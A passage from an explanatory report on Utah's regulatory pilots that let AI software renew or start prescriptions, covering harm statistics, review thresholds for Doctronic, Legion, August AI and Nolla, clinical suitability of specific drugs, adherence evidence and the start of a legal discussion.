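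If none of 250 cases led to harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, or 1,200 injured patients in 100,000 renewals. If none of the 1,250 cases in the first two phases combined led to harm, the limit would be about 0.24%, or 240 injured patients in 100,000 renewals. These limits come from the 3/*n* rule used for the Tianjin trial, which approximates the harm rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 5%.

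The real rate is probably far lower for most drugs on the list, but these samples are too small to show it, especially for individual medicines. If 25 of the 250 renewals were for apixaban and none of those patients bled, the true rate of serious bleeding could still be as high as 11%. The programme would need about 30,000 renewals without a single case to show that a harm affects fewer than one patient in 10,000. At its 2026 pace, that would take nearly ten years, even if every request ended in a renewal.

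These calculations assume that someone would find out about each injury. Doctronic must report harm that it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who collapses in June after a renewal in April will probably go to an emergency department that has no reason to contact the company. The agreement does not require Doctronic to follow up with every patient or search hospital records.

As in the Tianjin trial, the harm record in phase one reflects the decisions of both the software and the physicians. Researchers could estimate how many refusals prevented a dangerous renewal by following up the patients whose renewals physicians refused and checking whether the missing test results turned out to be abnormal.

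There is even less evidence of benefit. The state hoped to learn whether faster renewals help people keep taking their medicines, but after three months it had only anecdotes, such as those about round-the-clock access and support for several languages. The agreement also does not provide for a comparison group. If Doctronic's patients take their medicines more reliably than other people, that may be because people who seek out a renewal website are already keen to stay on them.

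### The medical licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the programme's immediate suspension. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical task for licensed practitioners, who must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They also objected that nobody had consulted them before the launch. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, said at a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen until patients had died.

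The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel it at any time. They also invited the board to examine the agreement rates and escalation figures as they came in. The department separately told KUER that the law had not required it to consult the board.

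The state's main argument is strong for phase one but weak for phases two and three. If prior review makes the programme safe, its safety in phase one is no reason to think it will stay safe once that review ends. The board's case also has a gap, because a physician working through a queue of renewal requests may not reassess patients as carefully as the letter describes. The state's May memorandum makes the same point about ordinary practice. A fair comparison would measure how often Doctronic and ordinary clinics each miss the same problems, but neither side had those figures.

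Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah who also has a medical degree, wanted the state to suspend and redesign the programme. He told KUER that flaws in how Doctronic collects data could expose patients to risk without producing anything useful. The results published since partly support his criticism, because they leave basic denominators unclear and came from the company's own reviewers.

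The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but it gained some influence. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and these led to the May proposals, including the removal of flecainide. The medical board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the state's AI office. When Utah later let software from another company, Nolla Health, start acne treatment, the board chose the physician who would oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

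## Programmes for psychiatric medicines and new prescriptions

Since approving Doctronic's programme, Utah has approved three more that involve prescriptions. Legion Health may renew psychiatric drugs, August AI may renew a broader range of medicines, and Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments to people who have never used them. All three start with prior review, and no public report up to early December 2026 shows that any of them has moved beyond that stage.

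| Programme | Medicines | What the software may decide | Prior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | About 15 psychiatric drugs | Renewal at the same dose | First 250 requests |
| August AI | About 148 long-term medicines | Renewal at the same dose | All renewals in the first phase |
| Nolla Health | Eight acne treatments for the skin | First prescription or renewal | First 100 patients, by two physicians |

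### Legion Health's psychiatric renewals

Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, signed its agreement with Utah in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The programme had still not started on 2 December, so it has no results yet. Legion planned to launch it by the end of the year, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026).

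The software may renew a drug for a patient who is stable on it, but it may not start a drug, switch to another or change a dose. Magyar Nemzet's *A világ első állama, ahol Dr. Mesterséges Intelligencia pszichiátriai gyógyszert ír fel* (2026) reports that the list has 15 medicines, including the antidepressants fluoxetine (Prozac) and sertraline (Zoloft). The state says the shortest list in its renewal programmes has "roughly 20" medicines, so Legion's may have grown. The agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, according to a summary from the Utah Office of AI Policy. Patients cannot use the service if they have recently changed drug or dose, or were in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

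Suppose a woman who has taken 50 mg of sertraline for two years wants a refill. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, she is told that AI is involved, proves her identity and her prescription, and answers a few questions about how she is doing. The software must pass her case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thinking, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if she asks for a person.

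A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and agreement with the software must exceed 98%. For the next 1,000 requests, physicians review the decisions afterwards and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, physicians check a random sample each month.

These limits allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's software would probably have failed, because the first physician to review its recommended renewals agreed with only 91% of them. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first test and almost no chance of passing the second. But by the time it failed the second test, about 30 disputed decisions would already have taken effect.

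Legion may also run short of time. The agreement lasts 12 months, and if that period began at signing, as Doctronic's did, about three months will remain at launch. Even at Doctronic's rate of about 257 requests a month, the first two phases would take nearly five months. Legion would then need an extension to reach monthly sampling.

### Why renewing the same dose is disputed

A prescription can become wrong because the patient has changed, even when the renewal looks exactly like the previous one. If the woman's depression is returning, 50 mg of sertraline may no longer be enough. If she has unrecognised bipolar disorder, an antidepressant can bring on mania.

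These changes are also hard to measure. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, while Doctronic's software cannot. No comparable device measures depression, so clinicians rely on how patients look and speak and what they report.

Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, doubts that patients' own answers are a safe basis for renewal. According to Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate*, he worries that patients may not recognise side effects, or may give whatever answers will get them the drug. Legion's safeguards could encourage such answers, because a woman with two sertraline tablets left may realise that admitting to suicidal thoughts will delay her renewal. Stopping sertraline suddenly can cause dizziness, irritability and a relapse.

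As with Doctronic, the agreement rate cannot reveal this problem because the software and the reviewing physician see the same answers. Legion could reach 99% agreement even if both missed every patient who conceals suicidal thoughts.

Ordinary care may do no better than Legion's software. A busy doctor may renew sertraline without asking the patient anything, whereas the software includes questions about suicidal thoughts, which some patients may find easier to disclose to a chatbot. The state's summary of the agreement mentions no comparison group that could show which does better.

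Kious also doubts that the service will do much for access. The state says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care, but someone who has never seen a psychiatrist has no prescription to renew. Those residents would benefit only indirectly, if psychiatrists used the time they saved on renewals to see new patients. Psychiatrists will save little time in the first two phases, because physicians must review every case. Existing patients would probably gain convenience, for $19 a month according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. That could still matter to patients who would otherwise miss doses.

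### August AI's changes to the renewal model

August AI's programme is closer to Doctronic's. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that it covers about 148 medicines and gives 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals to adults whose condition is stable. Licensed prescribers initially review renewals before they are issued, and in later phases review them afterwards.

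Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's account of the agreements, describes how the software checks each request against the Surescripts pharmacy records. It looks for drug interactions, gaps in the patient's supply and suicidal thinking. A gap matters because a patient who has stopped taking a drug is asking to restart it rather than continue it. With lamotrigine, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, restarting at the full dose can cause a dangerous rash, so doctors build the dose up again from the beginning.

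State officials also drew on their experience with Doctronic. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, listed additions including better links to electronic health records, stronger accountability for the company, and a formula for judging which prescriptions are too risky to include. The better record links could improve safety the most if they supply the hospital letters and blood tests that Doctronic's software lacks.

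### How Nolla's software starts an acne treatment

Nolla's programme, which began on 5 October, is Utah's first to let software start a patient on a medicine. Holland & Knight confirm that the agreement covers first-time prescriptions as well as renewals. Some critics had expected such a step. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* quotes John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, who feared a "slippery slope" from prescriptions to diagnostic tests. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

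Nolla's programme does not fit Mello's description exactly, because a different company applied for a separate agreement and members of the medical licensing board helped to develop it. But the state authorised new prescriptions before any public sign that Doctronic's renewals had moved beyond prior review.

Suppose a 24-year-old woman in Salt Lake City has had spots on her chin for six months and has never used a prescription treatment. She subscribes for $4.99, gives her medical history and uploads photographs of her face from five angles. The software has to identify the spots as acne and score their severity. Rosacea, a common cause of facial redness and spots, can look similar. A dermatologist could ask about flushing and feel for deep lumps that a photograph may not show.

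The software must then exclude patients who need a different kind of care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to block or escalate anyone under 18 and anyone who scores above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a standard scale of acne severity. Even mild acne can have a cause that a cream will not treat, such as a hormonal disorder or a steroid medicine. The state's published examples of exclusions include none of these causes, so finding them may depend on the software's questions.

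Unlike renewal software, this software has no previous prescription to copy, so it has to choose the drug. It can choose from eight, all applied to the skin, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka reçete yazma yetkisi aldı*. They include tretinoin, which helps to unblock pores, and clindamycin, an antibiotic. The software may not prescribe tablets, hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

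The software must also check that the chosen drug is safe for her. It excludes patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and those with a weakened immune system, impaired organ function or another known reason to avoid the treatment. Doctors usually avoid tretinoin in pregnancy as a precaution, but a woman who is three weeks pregnant may not know she is. A patient may also be using an acid or scrub from a shop, which could make irritation worse and would not appear in a pharmacy record.

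Follow-up consists of weekly check-ins. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients who are not improving go to a clinician. The clinician could also catch a wrong diagnosis if they reconsider whether the spots were acne. Acne creams often take two or three months to work, though, so a lack of improvement in the first few weeks is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

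In the first stage, two Utah-licensed physicians must approve the prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. By then the software has assessed the condition, excluded other patients, chosen the drug and checked its safety, and the physicians rely on the photographs and answers it collected. In the second stage, the software sends the order itself and physicians review every case weekly, so the woman could use a cream for several days before a doctor sees her file. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month. Unless the software escalates her case or she asks for a doctor, the pharmacist may be the only person who handles her prescription before she uses it.

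The state says elsewhere in its published answers that a clinician reviews AI diagnostic work "before it changes anyone's care", but for Nolla's patients that will be true only in the first stage.

### What Nolla must show to reduce review

The first stage covers 100 patients. The second covers another 400, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. KSL reports about 500, which may be the total for both stages. Nolla can advance only if its software agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time and catches every "hard stop", a case that the rules require it to block or escalate.

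The 95% threshold may be easier to reach than it sounds, because most people who sign up for an acne service have acne. If 96 of the first 100 patients have acne that suits one of the creams, software that diagnosed acne in everyone could reach 96% agreement and still misdiagnose the other four. The hard-stop rule would catch this only if the state counts a mistaken diagnosis as a missed hard stop. Measuring separately how often the software recognises other skin conditions would be a better test, though it would require many more than four such patients.

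The count also depends on how the state combines the two physicians' views. If each agrees with the software on 95% of cases, and their disagreements with it are unrelated, both will agree with it on about 90%. In that case, Nolla would pass if the state averaged the two physicians' agreement rates and fail if it required both to agree.

A record of no missed hard stops is reassuring only if enough patients should have triggered one. If five patients in a group of 100 should have been stopped and the software stopped all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Reviewers could test the hard stops more thoroughly with fictitious patients who mention a pregnancy or another exclusion in different ways.

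Fadul also pointed to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested before launch. KSL's report gives no accuracy figure for them and does not explain how anyone decided which answers were right. Neither Nolla nor August AI appears to have published results from its Utah patients.

Choosing acne limits the harm from a mistake. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the possible side effects are local irritation or dryness, but labels for clindamycin skin products also warn of a rare but severe bowel inflammation. Even so, a patient can usually stop using an irritating cream without lasting harm. At most about one in 20 prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey would let software start a low-risk drug without review, though some might have answered differently about an acne cream.

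Fadul would also like to treat patients from the age of 13, sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza, and says Nolla is exploring birth control. Results from treating acne would be weak evidence for most of these uses. A urinary infection, for example, usually needs an oral antibiotic and can spread to the kidneys if the treatment is wrong.

Flat monthly fees could also weaken the safeguards. Nolla and Legion both charge them, so each escalation uses a clinician's time and brings in no extra money. The state says that a company gains nothing under its agreements by escalating fewer cases, but because of the fees, regulators would still need to watch for a fall in escalations that better performance does not explain.

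### Outside evaluators and the two health systems

Utah announced outside evaluators along with the October programmes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine anonymised records of the software's decisions and test whether its safeguards can fail. Evaluators will also vet new proposals. The workload could be large, since the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 proposals for new pilots.

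Stevens links Mark Sendak of Vega Health, a health AI company, to the evaluator network. Sendak also belongs to the state's healthcare AI advisory group. The evaluators' independence will depend partly on whether they assess programmes they helped the state approve.

Records without names also limit what auditors can find. An auditor could discover that the software renewed sertraline after a patient reported signs of mania, but could not telephone her or find out whether she went to hospital the following week.

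Stevens reports that two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, signed master agreements that let them propose future pilots, but that they are not the evaluators. The agreements cover matters such as data privacy and AI governance. The two systems will test tools and report their findings, but they do not yet have prescribing results.

Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, expects most Utah patients to encounter these tools through the two health systems. Jim Hotaling of University of Utah Health spoke of keeping "a human in the loop", so the health systems' tools may help clinicians decide rather than issue prescriptions themselves. A renewal programme inside one of the health systems could use that system's records to check a patient's potassium before renewing lisinopril and to look for hospital admissions afterwards.

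### Comparable programmes elsewhere

Some services outside Utah use similar software but keep clinicians involved, so they don't provide evidence about prescriptions that no clinician has read. A press release from Nolla Health describes an acne service with "clinician oversight" in more than 40 states, at $59 a month. The Utah service costs less than a tenth of that, but the two may include different care, and the Utah price may not cover two physicians' reviews. Legion has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas through a clinic that employs licensed clinicians.

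Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have regulatory sandboxes, but having a sandbox does not mean that a state has approved automated prescribing. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it is still unsettled who would oversee AI used in clinical care in those states. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes how other states have concentrated on restrictions or enforcement. Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint in May 2026.

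Comparisons abroad include the Tianjin transplant trial, in which physicians kept a veto, and Europe's automated insulin systems, which only adjust a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. If Nolla reaches its second stage, its software will decide that a patient needs a medicine and send the order before any doctor has read the case.

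## Clinical arguments about which medicines can be renewed unreviewed

Critics of automated prescribing object less to renewals than to most other potential uses of such software. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, criticizes the state's approach to regulation but accepts that renewing stable, long-term medicines is less risky than diagnosis or surgery and well suited to automation. The clinical dispute is about how much a renewal involves and which medicines software can safely renew with the information it has. Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety, Oversight, and the Future* (2026) describes a renewal as a clinical checkpoint, because the patient's kidney function, other drugs or illness may have changed since the last prescription.

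### What a good renewal checks

According to an Associated Press report published by KSL, Doctronic's software relies on the patient's answers and a national pharmacy database. The table shows how far those two sources cover the checks a careful clinician would make.

| Check | Patient's answers | Pharmacy record | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis still holds | What the patient believes the drug is for | Indirect clues from other drugs | A new or revised diagnosis |
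| The medicine works | Symptoms and home readings | Almost nothing | Measurements taken at a clinic |
| Side effects | Those the patient can feel | Occasional clues, such as a gap in supply | Silent effects, such as high potassium |
| Interactions | Supplements and shop-bought drugs, if remembered | Most prescribed drugs | Drugs given in hospital |
| Pregnancy | A known or planned pregnancy | Almost nothing | A pregnancy the patient has not noticed |
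| Laboratory results | Perhaps the date of the last test | Nothing | The results and their trend |
| Overdue follow-up | The last visit, from memory | The date of the last prescription | The doctor's monitoring plan |

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) contrasts a full medical record (a "clinical narrative") with the pharmacy database (a "fill record"). One example is a patient taking an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The medical record would show the diagnosis, but the patient might not mention it.

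Patients' reports and pharmacy records work best for detecting problems that patients can feel and drugs that a pharmacy has dispensed, and worst for changes that only a test or measuring device reveals. A medicine is therefore a good candidate for unreviewed renewal if its main dangers cause early symptoms or appear in the pharmacy record, and its other dangers develop slowly.

### Seven medicines compared

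The next table applies this test to seven medicines or types of medicine, using standard prescribing and monitoring advice. The last column comes from a version of Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* published before the state removed flecainide.

| Medicine | What could go wrong unseen | How soon | Rule that would catch it | On Utah's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statin, for cholesterol | Muscle damage, often from an interaction | Days to weeks | Check new drugs; escalate muscle pain or dark urine | Yes, five |
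| Combined contraceptive pill | Stroke or clot after blood pressure rises or migraine with aura begins | Suddenly, at any time | Blood pressure reading within a year; specific questions about migraine and smoking | Yes, several |
| Levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid | Dose too high or too low | Months; weeks in pregnancy | Thyroid test within a year; escalate any pregnancy | Yes |
| SSRI antidepressant | Relapse, mania or suicidal thoughts | Days to months | Questions about mood; dose limits by age | Yes, five |
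| Sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure | High potassium, kidney damage or low blood pressure | Days to weeks | Recent kidney and potassium tests; block certain combinations | Yes |
| Lithium, for bipolar disorder | Poisoning | Days | Recent lithium level and kidney test | No |
| Warfarin, a blood thinner | Serious bleeding or a clot | Days | Recent clotting test | No |

Statins are the easiest medicines to justify renewing without review. US labels do not recommend routine liver tests for people who feel well, and severe muscle damage usually causes pain, weakness or dark urine. Drug interactions are a bigger problem. Someone who takes 40 mg of simvastatin and starts diltiazem, a blood-pressure drug, should cut the simvastatin to no more than 10 mg, because diltiazem slows its breakdown. Both drugs are on Utah's list and should appear in the pharmacy record, so a fixed rule could catch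 the combination more reliably than a tired doctor.

A woman on the combined pill who has begun to see zigzag lights before her headaches may have migraine with aura. Doctors usually advise women with it against pills that contain oestrogen, because of the risk of stroke. She can report the lights if the software includes a question about them. High blood pressure is another reason to avoid these pills, but she cannot feel it, so the software would need a recent reading. She could get one from a machine in a pharmacy without seeing a doctor.

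Levothyroxine replaces a missing hormone, and the right dose depends on a blood test that doctors usually repeat each year. Taking slightly too much for a long time can cause an irregular heartbeat and thin the bones, often with few symptoms. One 90-day renewal without a recent test will seldom do much harm, though a series of them might. In pregnancy, the need for the hormone rises within weeks, and the foetus depends on the mother's supply. Calcium and iron tablets interfere with absorption, and patients can buy both without a prescription, so a pharmacy record may not show them.

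A dose of the SSRI citalopram can become too high without anyone changing it. US labelling limits people over 60 to 20 mg a day because higher doses can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a man who has taken 40 mg a day for years can exceed the limit just by getting older. Software can catch this from his age and dose alone, but it relies entirely on his honesty to detect suicidal thoughts.

Sacubitril-valsartan is the hardest of the five to justify renewing without review. A patient's potassium can rise to a dangerous level within days if they become dehydrated or also take spironolactone, another heart-failure drug on the list. They may have no symptoms until their heartbeat becomes irregular. The pharmacy record can show whether the patient also takes lisinopril or a related drug, a forbidden combination because it can make the throat swell, but neither the record nor the patient's answers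 can replace a potassium test.

Lithium and warfarin have such a narrow margin between a useful and a harmful dose that doctors test patients' blood regularly for as long as they take either drug. Even a normal result gives limited protection, because a woman whose lithium level is safe on Monday could be poisoned by the weekend if she has a stomach illness and takes ibuprofen. A renewal check shows a patient's condition only on that day, so the length of the supply also affects safety. A 90-day renewal leaves three times as long for a change to go unnoticed as a 30-day one.

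Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* quotes a 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Gerke, Cohen and Parikh, who would exclude medicines that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition could change quickly. The second exclusion depends on the patient, so a list of drugs cannot enforce it.

### Whether Utah's list follows its own rule

Utah's list includes drugs that usually require blood tests, although the Utah memorandum claims that it excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, and therefore the drugs most sensitive to recent clinical changes. Nonalgorithmic points out that patients need blood tests to use levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan safely. The same is usually true of spironolactone and furosemide, which are both on the list. The memorandum's claim is true only if "routine monitoring" means the frequent testing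 that lithium and warfarin need.

The memorandum itself also undermines the claim. In it, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 for chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb sodium and potassium levels. Several other diuretics on the list can do the same, but the office proposes no similar test for them.

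It proposes stricter rules for apixaban, clopidogrel and rivaroxaban, which reduce clotting. Before each renewal, the software would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer any "yes" to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days. The patient would see a physician at about day 90 and then twice a year, and would need current laboratory results on file. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.

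Some listed medicines should rarely need renewal. US labelling limits ketorolac, a strong anti-inflammatory painkiller, to five days in total because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage. It advises against taking metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, for more than 12 weeks because longer use can cause lasting involuntary movements. If the software renewed either drug for 90 days, the prescription would be wrong even if the dose and the patient's name matched the old label. A limit on the total duration of treatment would block both renewals.

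Such a limit would also partly address Gerke and her co-authors' concern about renewals without a defined end point, which they argue could remove conversations in which a doctor and patient decide to stop a drug. Someone who started omeprazole for eight weeks of heartburn may still be taking it six years later. He has no side effects or drug interactions, so every renewal looks safe and nobody asks whether he still needs it.

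### Rules and missing data

Writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public materials to show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, Nonalgorithmic reports. They conclude, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

A rule that escalates anyone with a potassium level above 5.5 will miss a patient whose level is 6.1 if the result is in a hospital record that the software cannot open. Adding more rules of this kind would not help, and neither would better calibration, because the software's confidence could be appropriate for the data it has even though the potassium result is missing.

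Other rules escalate a case when information is missing. If the programme requires a potassium result from the past six months, the same patient goes to a doctor because the software has no result. The state's proposal for chlorthalidone works this way. The objection is much weaker against these rules, though it is decisive against rules that escalate only when a value is abnormal.

Rules about missing data work only for information that can be expected in advance. The programme can require a potassium result for everyone on sacubitril-valsartan, but it has no obvious way to require a letter that may not exist, such as one from a hospital doctor saying that the drug was stopped last month. Retrieving the full record, which the state wants Doctronic to offer, could reveal such a letter, but patients may decline.

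Requiring test results also sends more patients to clinicians, including many who have no regular doctor and no recent tests. This seems justified for levothyroxine or sacubitril-valsartan, but for statins it would mostly cause delay.

A clinician who lacks the results is no better placed, but prior review can still help if the clinician notices what is missing and asks for it, as Doctronic's physicians sometimes did. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a study of AI-assisted prescription checking by pharmacists, the software examined each prescription without access to earlier medicines, allergies, or kidney and liver function. The study notes that some doses cannot be fully judged without laboratory results. Of its 213 prescriptions, 11 (5.2%) had an inappropriate dose, but that count could include only errors detectable without those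 results.

### Problems that a renewal visit can catch

Even if the software had every relevant test result, automated renewal could cause patients to miss other care, because doctors use renewals to bring them in. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that an expiring prescription prompts a visit at which the doctor can also check on other health problems and offer preventive care. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months, a period that two 90-day renewals would cover.

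In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a law professor and physician at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while renewing a drug. A clinician would consider whether the drug had caused it. A chatbot can also ask about new symptoms, but sending every patient who reports one to a doctor would use up much of the time that automation saves, because headaches are common. A looser rule would leave the software to decide which headaches matter.

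A doctor who won't renew lisinopril without a visit is using the drug as an incentive to attend, but a patient who can't get an appointment then loses both the drug and the check-up. Clinics could instead send reminders for blood tests and cancer screening on a schedule separate from renewals. Doctronic's agreement keeps some of the incentive to attend by requiring a visit after a set number of renewals. It is unclear whether patients would attend as reliably without an expiring prescription. The answer probably differs between patients who see their doctor twice a year anyway and those who go only when their tablets run out.

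### How clinicians handle renewals now

Opponents of automation often assume that a clinician who renews a prescription makes the checks in the first table. A commentary in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) counters that sceptics compare the software with a well-rested doctor who knows the patient's whole history, when real care often means long waits and short, transactional visits.

The state's memorandum describes ordinary practice in similar terms. In primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests and does only a limited review of each patient's recent tests or blood pressure. Emergency doctors may rely on the same pharmacy database as Doctronic, or on the patient's word. Telehealth doctors renew medicines for people they have never met, usually without earlier records. Most states let pharmacists supply an emergency or continuation refill of a long-term medicine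 if they cannot reach the prescriber. The exceptions are Arizona and Oklahoma, which allow it only in a declared emergency.

By 2021, about 96% of general hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors in the US had certified electronic records, according to the memorandum, but the systems often fail to exchange information. That is partly why the state decided not to require Doctronic to have the full record.

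Clinicians still have some advantages over the software. As the memorandum acknowledges, an emergency doctor can examine the patient and take a blood pressure. A primary care doctor with sixty requests in her queue may not open the test results, but she can if a request looks odd. Software limited to pharmacy data can only ask the patient or escalate the request.

Researchers cannot settle the argument without knowing how often human clinicians renew a medicine that they should have changed or stopped. Utah concedes that national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited, and there appears to be no reliable figure for the error rate. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether the safety concerns that reviewers flagged in Utah reflect better or worse care than usual.

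An audit could supply the missing rate. Reviewers with access to full records would judge a random sample of renewals from ordinary clinics and from the software, without knowing the source of each. The audit would need about 3,800 renewals from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 2% and a 3% error rate. Doctronic's software had completed fewer than 600 by the end of September.

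### Harm from running out of medicine

Delayed renewals can also harm patients. An emergency doctor writing for MS NOW describes a woman in her 60s who came to the emergency department because her blood-pressure tablets had run out days earlier. Her own doctor had no appointment for weeks, and nobody would approve a renewal by phone. She waited four hours and paid far more than an office visit would have cost, for a drug she had taken successfully for five years. The emergency doctor still opposes Utah's programme because it removes the physician instead of making physicians easier to reach.

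One patient's story can't show how often this happens, and the national figures are too broad to show it either. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed (non-adherence). The estimate covers every reason for missing doses, including cost, side effects and a decision to stop. It also doesn't show that missed doses caused all the deaths. In drug trials, people who take even placebo tablets reliably tend to live longer than those who take them erratically, so the two groups must differ in other ways.

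Utah's commerce department says that renewals make up about 80% of medication activity and that delays are a major cause of missed doses, according to Medical Economics (2026). The 80% figure indicates how much work automation might take over, but not how many patients run out of medicine while waiting for approval or what happens to them.

Medicines vary as much in the harm a lapse causes as in the harm a bad renewal causes, but the two rankings differ. Missing a week of a statin or a few days of levothyroxine, which the body clears slowly, has little effect. A woman who runs out of contraceptive pills can become pregnant within the month, and someone who stops an SSRI suddenly may have withdrawal symptoms within days. Both a lapse and a bad renewal are dangerous with apixaban, because a gap can soon lead to a stroke and an unsuitable renewal can cause bleeding.

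In a hypothetical clinic, 20 of every 1,000 renewal requests are for medicines that a doctor should change or stop. Reviewing requests before renewal catches 10 of these, but the wait leaves 50 other patients without their medicine for a week. Review then does more good than harm only if an unsuitable renewal is, on average, more than five times as harmful as a week without medicine. If the clinic shortened the wait so that only five patients went without medicine for a week, an unsuitable renewal would only have to be more than half as harmful as that week.

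Software could also avoid some gaps in treatment by issuing a short supply while a doctor reviews the case. Pharmacists in Utah can provide a similar emergency refill, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. A short supply would suit a patient on apixaban whose kidney test is overdue, since refusing the drug until the result arrives could cause the stroke it is meant to prevent. But a patient who reports black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, needs a doctor the same day rather than a short supply.

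### Whether easier renewal improves adherence

Utah presents better adherence as one of the programme's main benefits. Gerke and her co-authors accept that automated refill programmes have meaningfully increased adherence to drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. But they caution that renewal alone does not address cost, side effects, complicated treatment schedules or difficulty understanding health information, according to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

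The older evidence may not apply well to Doctronic. In a typical automatic refill programme, the pharmacy prepares the next supply of a prescription that a doctor has already authorised, so a forgetful patient does not have to remember to request it. With Doctronic, the patient has to notice that he is running out, visit the website, prove his identity and pay. The service should help patients who remember in time but can't reach a prescriber more than it helps those who forget.

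Independent Women (2026), an advocacy group that favours the programme, cites a poll in which 20% of patients who did not follow their medication schedule had failed to renew early enough. If that figure is roughly right, even perfectly timed renewals would not help the other 80%, who missed doses for other reasons. Renewals might also not help those in the 20% who delayed because of cost or side effects.

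A common measure of adherence can also make automated supply look more effective than it is:

proportion of days covered = days on which the patient has a supply ÷ days in the period

Suppose a man runs out of lisinopril for 20 days in a 180-day period. He has tablets for 160 of the 180 days, so his coverage is 89%. Automatic renewal raises it to 100%, but if he takes a tablet on only 120 days in either case, his treatment has not improved. He may be skipping doses because lisinopril gives him a cough, a common side effect that more tablets would not fix. Doctronic's chatbot does ask about side effects and how patients take their medicine, so it could discover the reason and pass him to a doctor who could change the drug. The benefit would then come from the questions and the referral rather than the renewal.

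A randomised trial could separate these effects. Researchers would offer the service to half of a group of patients whose prescriptions were about to expire and leave the rest with their usual arrangements. They would compare the two halves, including people who were offered the service but never used it, on days without medicine, blood pressure and hospital admissions.

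## Who may lawfully issue a prescription

In the United States, even a clinically sound renewal can be unlawful under two separate sets of rules, one for prescribers and one for products. State licensing law determines who may prescribe, and federal drug law requires a prescription from someone with that authority. If prescribing software is a medical device, its maker usually also needs FDA authorisation before putting it on the market. Neither a state licence nor FDA authorisation would substitute for the other.

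### The practitioner requirement

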